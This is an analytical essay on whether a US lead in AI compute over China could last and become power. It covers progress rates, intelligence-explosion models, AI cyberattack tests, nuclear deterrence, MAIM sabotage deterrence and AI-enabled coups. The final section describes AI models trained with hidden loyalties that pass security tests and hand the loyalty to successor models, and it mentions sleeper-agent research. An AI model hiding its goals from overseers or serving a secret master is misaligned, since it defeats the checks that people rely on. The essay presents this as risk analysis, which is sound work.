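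The rate for algorithms is the less certain of the two. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold lead would last about 12 months. But GPT-4's training run was about two million times as large as their biggest, and they warn that careful selection of data may matter less at such sizes.

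Progress may now be much faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and other developers have sped up as much, doubling the pace means squaring *g*, from 15 to 225. A tenfold lead would then amount to about 5 months of progress, or between 3.4 and 7.8 months across METR's range.

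| Leader's advantage in compute | Lead at *g* = 5 | Lead at *g* = 15 | Lead at *g* = 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 5 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 17 times | 21 months | 13 months | 6 months |

The ratios of 3, 5 and 17 come from Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030. If China's chip production grew slowly, the ratio would be 17 under strict enforcement and 5 under a looser policy. At *g* = 15, that difference would add about five and a half months to the American lead. If production grew fast, the ratios would be 5 and 3, and strict enforcement would add about two months. At *g* = 225, both gains would be half as large.

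The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, use equally good algorithms and put the same share of their chips into their best model. A follower that grows more slowly falls further behind. If the follower grows tenfold a year and the leader fifteenfold, the follower needs 12 months to cover a tenfold gap, but by then the gap has grown to fifteenfold and would take 14 months to cover. At present, the errors that make the formula overstate the lead seem larger. The best Chinese public model is about three months behind the best American one, which is the lag the formula would give at *g* = 15 if the American developer had only twice the effective compute.

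### Why three months can be a bigger lead than before

A lead in months and a lead in capability can move in opposite directions. If the leader always has ten times the follower's effective compute, faster progress shortens its lead in months but leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. If the follower instead always needs three months to copy each of the leader's releases, faster progress widens the gap. Three months are worth a twofold gap when effective compute grows 15-fold a year (*g* = 15), and nearly a fourfold gap when it grows 225-fold (*g* = 225).

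Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 147.1 in April 2025 to 150.3 in October 2025 and 158.6 in March 2026. A three-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 1.7 points at the earlier pace and 5 at the later one. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so the size of the change is uncertain.

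### What erodes a lead

Better algorithms and cheaper chips help leaders and followers at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The "access effect" lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets the same budget buy a better model, so large investors reach new capabilities first. Smaller companies reach them later and individuals later still, but by then the large investors have more advanced ones.

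The simplest version of the model assumes that budgets stay fixed and everyone benefits equally from each efficiency improvement. If efficiency triples every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's current capabilities in about 25 months, but it stays 25 months behind because the leader keeps advancing too.

The gap does close when a task has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute gains almost nothing. For dangerous capabilities, a ceiling could mean that a follower's model does as much harm as the leader's. The lead then determines how much time there is to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use the time to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology,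 where an attack may be easier than a cure. Some biological models also need little compute. The protein predictor AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the operations used to train GPT-3, so a lead in chips would hardly delay anyone who wanted to build something similar.

Followers can also skip some of the work by using published methods or distilling the leader's models. Open or stolen weights give them the whole model. Theft would immediately erase a lead in model quality, but a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies, and would have to steal again when the next model was ready.

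Developers have closed off publication as one way for efficiency gains to spread. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then efficiency gains were spreading mainly through employees who changed jobs.

### What renews it

A leader can use its extra chips for experiments and so find the next improvement first. It can also sell access to its models and buy more chips with the revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, and OpenAI's passed $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026). Chinese AI companies earn far less and so have less to reinvest, though their government can make up part of the difference.

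Extra research effort speeds up progress less than proportionally, partly because parallel teams repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a parameter λ, where ten times the effort makes progress 10^λ times as fast. If λ were 0.5, a tenfold advantage in research effort would make progress only about three times as fast.

### When AI does the research

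Human researchers are scarce and take decades to train. If AI could do their work, a developer could use its chips to run AI researchers, and each improvement in its algorithms would let the same chips run more of them. Amodei wrote in 2025 that, for this reason, a temporary lead could "be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

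Eth and Davidson argued the same year that full automation of AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which software improves faster and faster without any new chips. For Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Davidson and Houlden then modelled how fast and how far such an explosion could go. The outcome depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort on software doubles.

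Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. After one doubling of efficiency, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But improvements get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. With twice as many researchers, it therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the last one. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and progress slows. Acceleration requires *r* above 1, and it ends when software approaches the best that is physically possible.

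Nobody has measured *r* well. Whitfill and Wu cite research by Erdil and colleagues that found that *r* could be above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields.

### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

The calculation above leaves out the need for AI researchers to test ideas by training models. A million of them sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. People who expect rapid progress reply that better researchers would design better experiments and learn more from small ones.

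The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, and the condition for an explosion is *r* > 1. If σ is below 1, compute caps the total research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because, if it were true, a fixed team of humans could have started an explosion without AI.

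Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in operations, they got a σ of 2.58. They then measured it by how many experiments close to the size of a frontier training run it could support. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because frontier models grew faster than compute prices fell. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

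The data can't show which estimate is right. They cover 27 company-years and include no separate figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

A shortage of human labour could also hold back AI progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, only people can do some research tasks, and extra AI labour on the other tasks can't make up for a shortage of people. Cheaper AI doesn't remove this limit unless AI also learns the remaining tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour as a possible bottleneck, alongside compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the next model.

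Three of those four bottlenecks are shortages of chips. A compute bottleneck would therefore make a software explosion less likely and a large stock of chips more valuable. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could not make up for the shortage with clever AI researchers, because it would lack the chips to test their ideas.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. An earlier internal test compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's judgment at difficult points in real research sessions. The two matched 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says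 Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

METR attributed most of the doubling in pace at Anthropic to AI's contribution and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to double because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

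Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more limited conclusion about the feedback loop. Extra AI labour has already doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear at five or ten times the pace, and Davidson always found later bottlenecks the most plausible kind.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), disputes that AI agents caused the recent speedup in AI progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training and AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Both could be the same one-time gain, which Anthropic reached later. If so, progress should continue at the new rate rather than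 keep accelerating.

OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss are a second kind of evidence. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code, hoping that developers would agree on shared limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

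This doesn't mean that effective compute is now growing seven times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training produced most of the progress, so the starting rate was unusually low. The test set was also small. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. If that is right, a developer can hold a large advantage in chips for years before the advantage shows in its models.

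Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 22 points apart on a capability index. Capability indices have no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

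### When a chip lead grows, holds or fades

Whether faster research helps the leader depends on how much of that research spreads to the follower. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's chips, and both stocks grow fivefold a year. If algorithms spread immediately, the two differ only in chips, and the gap in effective compute stays at tenfold. If no algorithms spread and progress depends only on chips, the follower repeats the leader's path 17 months later, because it needs that long to acquire as many chips as the leader has now. The leader's algorithms improve during those months, which multiplies the tenfold gap in effective compute.

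The table compares the two cases at the earlier pace (*g* = 15, with algorithms improving threefold a year) and at the doubled pace (*g* = 225, with algorithms improving 45-fold). The second row assumes that the faster pace has already lasted 17 months.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Lead if algorithms spread at once | Lead if each side must find its own |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months, a 10-fold gap | 17 months, a 48-fold gap |
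| 45-fold | 5 months, a 10-fold gap | 17 months, a 2,300-fold gap |

The present gap of about three months is shorter than any of these, which suggests that a great deal still leaks. Distillation and China's ability to concentrate its chips on a few strong models probably explain part of the short gap. Followers also have their own human researchers, who can find improvements without ten times the chips. But American developers now publish little and keep some of their best models to themselves. If AI takes over their research while they keep its results secret, the lead would move towards the bottom right of the table. A compute bottleneck would slow algorithmic progress and keep the gap closer to 48-fold, but it would not shorten the delay.

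A chip lead fades if the follower's stock of chips grows faster than the leader's, or if the capabilities that matter reach a ceiling. Automation could cause the follower's stock to grow faster. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. They expect a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also speeds up chip design and production, to spread power across many countries and industries. Export controls would help the leader less in that case, because a follower with enough factories could build the chips it couldn't buy.

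## Whether a lead in capability could become lasting power over other states

A state with better AI than its rivals has power over them only if it can turn that AI into force or wealth they can't match. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, a lead in technology and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Domination requires more than the ability to destroy a rival, since Russia and the United States can each destroy the other but neither dominates. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that it may require safety from present and future attacks.

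Warnings about a lead in AI capability usually claim that the leader could defeat every rival, would choose to, and could then keep its position. Each of these claims can be true without the others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union in those years, but it didn't use its bombs to stop the Soviets from building their own.

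### Cyber operations

To win by hacking, the leading state would have to find flaws in a rival's software, break into its most important networks, avoid detection, disable many systems at once, and then gain a lasting advantage while the rival was paralysed. AI has advanced furthest on the early steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no way in left on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model had only just beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network.

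Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At that price, one attempt on each of 10,000 similar networks would cost about $1.7 million, which almost any state could afford. A lead in hacking therefore depends more on having the better model than on having more chips, and a rival with an equally good model could soon do much the same.

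The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict public users. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

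The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from a successful cyberattack to lasting power over another state. A country can usually repair its computers, and in the meantime it still has its army and any nuclear weapons. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that US generals have indicated they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. A state that wanted to dominate a nuclear power by hacking would also need to disable that power's nuclear forces.

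The leader would also be vulnerable. Lohn told the congressional commission that writing patches for software flaws is easier than getting them installed, because some systems are hard to shut down and patches occasionally crash computers. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack everyone who hasn't installed it. An American lead in finding flaws could therefore give rivals a large supply of new attack tools. In April 2026, Lohn thought it was unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and a test without defenders can't show which it would help more.

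### Defeating nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attempt to dominate it as long as it could retaliate after a first strike. To take away that ability, a state leading in AI would have to find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy nearly all of them at once, cut communications with any that survived, and shoot down any missiles those launched. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might be able to do this.

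Such an attack has to work almost perfectly the first time. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The leader's chance of stopping them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and on average three get through. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.983% chance of stopping each one.

Real failures would be correlated. A single flaw in the missile defences might let through dozens of warheads or none, so complete success could be more likely than calculated, and failure much worse. AI might improve the odds through better sensors and simulations. But no government could rehearse the whole attack, so its leaders would have to rely on a prediction and could lose cities if it were wrong.

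Progress towards a disarming strike could be dangerous long before one became possible. A state that doubted its weapons would survive might build more of them, keep them ready to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire without orders. Each of these makes an accidental war more likely.

### New weapons

A leader might instead invent weapons that its rivals cannot counter. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the pace of invention more important than any particular weapon, since a state with superhuman AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons before others had caught up with the last. But after inventing a weapon, a state still needs engineers to test it, factories to produce it in large numbers, and armed forces to learn to use it.

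Michael Mazarr, a defence researcher at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that many advantages of advanced AI would take years to become tangible, because scientists have to validate discoveries and manufacturers have to make the goods. He also expects progress to be uneven, because he thinks causes in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making interact in too many ways for greater intelligence to produce proportional gains.

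Mass production is probably the United States' greatest weakness in turning an AI lead into lasting power, because China has a much larger manufacturing sector. But software updates could improve targeting, planning or jamming on existing drones and missiles, so a lead of a few months could affect a war through software first.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's essay, which presents its conclusions as tentative, starts from the fact that economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce still more output, and its growth rate would rise as it got bigger. Forethought represents this as

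*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies the formula to a leader that starts with 60% of world output and a single bloc that has the rest, with no trade or exchange of technology between them.

| Leader's output, compared with the start | Other bloc's output, compared with the start | Leader's share of the world |
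|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 98% |

The leader's share of output rises slowly at first. The leader has to multiply its output tenfold, which requires more mines, power stations and factories, before its share reaches 86%. During that time, other states can see what is happening and respond.

A country with less than half of world output can't win by outgrowing the others if they all trade with one another, because their combined economy grows faster. The United States has about 25%. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, and compares this with the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output grew eightfold. A similar rise would give the United States about 70%, which makes sense if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since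 eight times 25% would exceed 100%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and the chip supply chain is the clearest example. Forethought argues that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, each country's share of world output would stay the same and the larger economy would still pull ahead. But in practice the losses would be unequal, because a bloc that included ASML and TSMC would lose much less than one that had to replace them. The leader would therefore depend on the Netherlands and Taiwan staying on its side.

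Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell to them. If a German company learned from American AI systems how to build better robots, the robots and much of the know-how would end up in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

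Forethought thinks the most likely version of that effort is that the United States and its allies extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The extended controls would have to cover AI services and advanced machines as well as chips. US policy in 2026 was far from this, since the government was letting Chinese companies apply to buy H200 chips and to rent large clusters abroad.

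A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, which may be too slow to keep up with AI-driven progress. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. The same delay leaves a wider gap in AI capability when progress is faster, and *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* makes the same point about national output. If output doubles every year, a follower three months behind has 16% less than the leader. If it doubles every month, the follower has an eighth as much.

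Forethought thinks it unlikely, though plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If this capital doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Forethought initially estimated that doubling would take about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion, but later came to see faster doubling as more plausible. Even with faster doubling, the company would need its government to allow this growth.

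### Choosing to dominate, and staying ahead

Governments may have good reasons not to use a decisive advantage. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the factors that hold people back, such as reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, would not apply to an artificial system. While people remain in charge of AI, their caution still matters, although AI could weaken it by making an attack seem less risky.

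A government could become dominant through economic growth by refusing to share technology. It could describe every step as ordinary security policy, and would never face a single decision like launching a first strike. That makes this route easier to choose than a first strike, but slower.

Economists and strategists disagree about whether a lead would last. In one view RAND describes, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, as they did with earlier technologies, and only the speed is uncertain. In the other, AI lets the leader entrench itself permanently. Forethought gives one way this might happen. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead for good. Without that energy, its growth would eventually slow as technology approached its limits, and other countries would close the gap. Those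 countries would have strong reasons to stop the leader from claiming so much, and a leader with 60% of world output might manage to claim only 60% of the energy.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

A rival could intervene before any of these routes works. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that any major power would sabotage another's project before letting it gain sole control of superintelligence. If every state expects this, no state gains by bidding for dominance. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

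Under MAIM, states spy on each other's AI projects and make clear in advance how they would respond to dangerous ones. They might begin by covertly spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or the power plants that supply them. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research fully autonomously. They think this is the most likely way for one state to leap ahead, and also a likely way for everyone to lose control of AI.

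Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM instead relies on attacking before the danger arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that this makes some criticisms of MAIM irrelevant. For example, they say sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

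As Mazarr summarises it, the strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which stops the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and other AI capabilities, and competitiveness, which keeps other countries from reaching superintelligence first. Chip controls serve both nonproliferation and competitiveness. They also resemble sabotage, since Hendrycks and Khoja list fragile chip supply chains among the weak points that a hostile state could exploit for months or years.

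Yet MAIM depends on each side seeing what the other is doing, and a country under export controls has reason to hide its AI work. CSIS expects China to conceal its strengths as well as its weaknesses, perhaps by placing AI clusters at aluminium smelters, where their power use would not stand out. It suggests the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen. If so, the controls would make the deterrent less reliable.

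### Visibility, red lines and escalation

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns what states can know about each other's projects. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, because outsiders can see little of it and nobody has agreed where the limits are. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to premature attacks. They reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections and constant communication.

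They are right that states would be suspicious of each other anyway. But they also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Until inspections begin, states would be making that threat based on poor information, so this early period could be the most dangerous.

The paper *Refining MAIM* from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads illustrates both problems. It is hard to say what share would count as an intelligence recursion, and a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to measure that share, since Anthropic itself relies on ratings by its own models.

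Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. No state has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, though nobody knows exactly what would provoke an American response. The comparison is imperfect, because a change in who does the research at an AI company is less obvious than a blackout. MIRI's David Abecassis adds that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

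Mazarr doubts that states could carry out the threat, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the targets are exposed, because frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily and many AI companies have weak security.

The two sides partly have different goals in mind. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but delaying its largest training run might take only a few. Epoch AI found just three Chinese data centers in the same class as Huawei's Horinger site. But even one strike on these sites would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

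A determined state might also ignore the threat. Mazarr's colleague Iskander Rehman and others argued that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. Mazarr sees a risk that the threat would instead push states to move faster, because whichever side reached superintelligence first could then block any attack.

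The sharpest disagreement is over whether states should protect their data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to avoid protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat. Mazarr warns that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and instead wants states to disperse, conceal and harden their data centers, promise not to attack each other's AI, and make society more resilient.

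Who is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. If it comes through many small, uneven steps, no single step would justify an attack, and protecting data centers makes an attack less tempting. If one project could leap far ahead within months, strong protection for its data centers would also shield a bid for dominance. The cyber results of 2026 give some support to each side. In eight months, models progressed from breaking into weak networks to breaking into hardened ones, but they still failed the hardest challenges on real software.

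### Whether excluding China makes war more likely

Chip controls could reduce conflict by keeping new weapons from a hostile state, or by making the gap so wide that it gives up the race, as some of the race models predict. They could also provoke a state that sees its position getting worse. A simple comparison shows how both could happen. On a scale from 0 to 1, let *q* be what China expects if it waits, *w* what it expects from attacking now, and *L* the value of the foreign chips it would lose by going to war. It attacks if

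*w* − *L* > *q*.

Suppose China's chance of winning a war (*w*) is 0.5, the value of the chip access it would lose by attacking (*L*) is 0.2, and the value of its prospects if it waits (*q*) is 0.4. Attacking is worth *w* − *L*, or 0.3, so China waits. If chip controls lower *q* to 0.35 and *L* to 0.1, attacking is worth 0.4 and China does better by attacking. But if the controls also weaken its armed forces enough to lower *w* to 0.4, attacking is worth 0.3 and China waits again. The controls discourage war only if they reduce China's chance of winning by more than they reduce its reasons for keeping the peace.

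People who warn that chip controls could provoke a war usually cite Japan in 1941. The United States cut off Japan's oil that summer, and by December Japan had gone to war, partly to seize oil fields in South-East Asia. Losing access to new chips is less urgent than losing oil, because the chips a country already owns keep working for years. Japan could also pump oil from captured wells, but TSMC's plants would be of little use to China without foreign machines, materials and engineers.

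China's behaviour so far doesn't suggest desperation. It has responded to four years of controls with smuggling, subsidies and its own export bans, and its government has held back imports of H200s that the US would allow. Mazarr notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no sense that strategic defeat is approaching. This is only weak evidence about the future, because Chinese models are still just a few months behind. China would have more to fear if the controls began to work as their strongest supporters hope.

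States with little AI of their own may be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Nvidia depends on TSMC's plants in Taiwan, while Huawei's much smaller output comes mainly from factories in China. A blockade that stopped Taiwanese production for a year would therefore reduce the supply of new chips far more for the United States than for China. The effect would be like that of the sabotage MAIM describes, but without an attack on American soil. Existing American data centers would keep running, so the blockade would slow the United States down without erasing its lead.

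China would also lose compute if it moved against Taiwan's chip factories. By ChinaTalk's estimates, about two-thirds of the compute Chinese companies use comes from foreign chips, and more than half of that is rented abroad, where other governments could cut it off at once. Tighter rules on smuggling and rental would shrink this share and so weaken one of China's reasons to leave the factories alone. Licensed sales and rentals would preserve that reason, but they would also help China catch up.

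## How a few people with most of the compute could seize power

The main argument against keeping AI developers few is that whoever controls the best AI in the leading state might use it against that state's own courts, legislature and voters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument in the most detail. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the human supporters a coup normally needs. The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, which is well beyond anything available in 2025.

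### Why coups have needed many people

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites overthrew governments by force or threats more than 200 times. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how these coups succeed. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince the whole army that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that senior generals support them, and occupy important buildings. If nobody objects, they win. A minority of the army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because no soldier can safely find out what the others think.

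The plotters still need enough people to make the announcement believable, and any of them may reveal the plot. If each member independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, a plot of 200 people stays secret about 2% of the time and a plot of five about 90% of the time. Once in power, the new rulers need far more help. After one coup in Ghana, so much of society opposed the officers that they handed power back to a more democratic government.

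An executive coup is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and removes the checks on their own power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but are less secure against executive coups. Even so, the leader needs officials to carry out each step and has to give them justifications they can accept.

### AI workers loyal to one leader

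Forethought's first risk factor is that AI could replace those soldiers and officials with workers that obey one person. This could happen even if the leader isn't planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a hostile power rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations they would carry out an illegal order. Davidson believes current US law might even allow robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief.

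The number of AI workers someone can run depends on how much compute they have. An AI running around the clock works about five times as many hours as a person, by Forethought's count. If each AI worker needs the equivalent of one H100, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could do the work of 8.7 million people, and a tenth of those chips could do the work of 870,000. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

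One chip per worker is only a guess, and today's AI couldn't do most of those jobs. But Forethought expects a leading company to be able to run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain. A few people who controlled part of a company's chips could have a larger staff than most governments, and that staff wouldn't leak information or resign.

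### Hidden loyalties

AI could also appear to serve its users while secretly working for someone else. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI, then orders it to give the next model a hidden loyalty. That model helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. Eventually the company supplies AI to the armed forces, where it passes every security test and waits for an order.

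In 2025, secretly training AI models to be loyal to a few people would have required a lot of skilled technical work, so employees would probably have noticed. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but the deception was basic and easy to find. Automating the research would remove the employees who might notice, and more capable models might hide their loyalties better.

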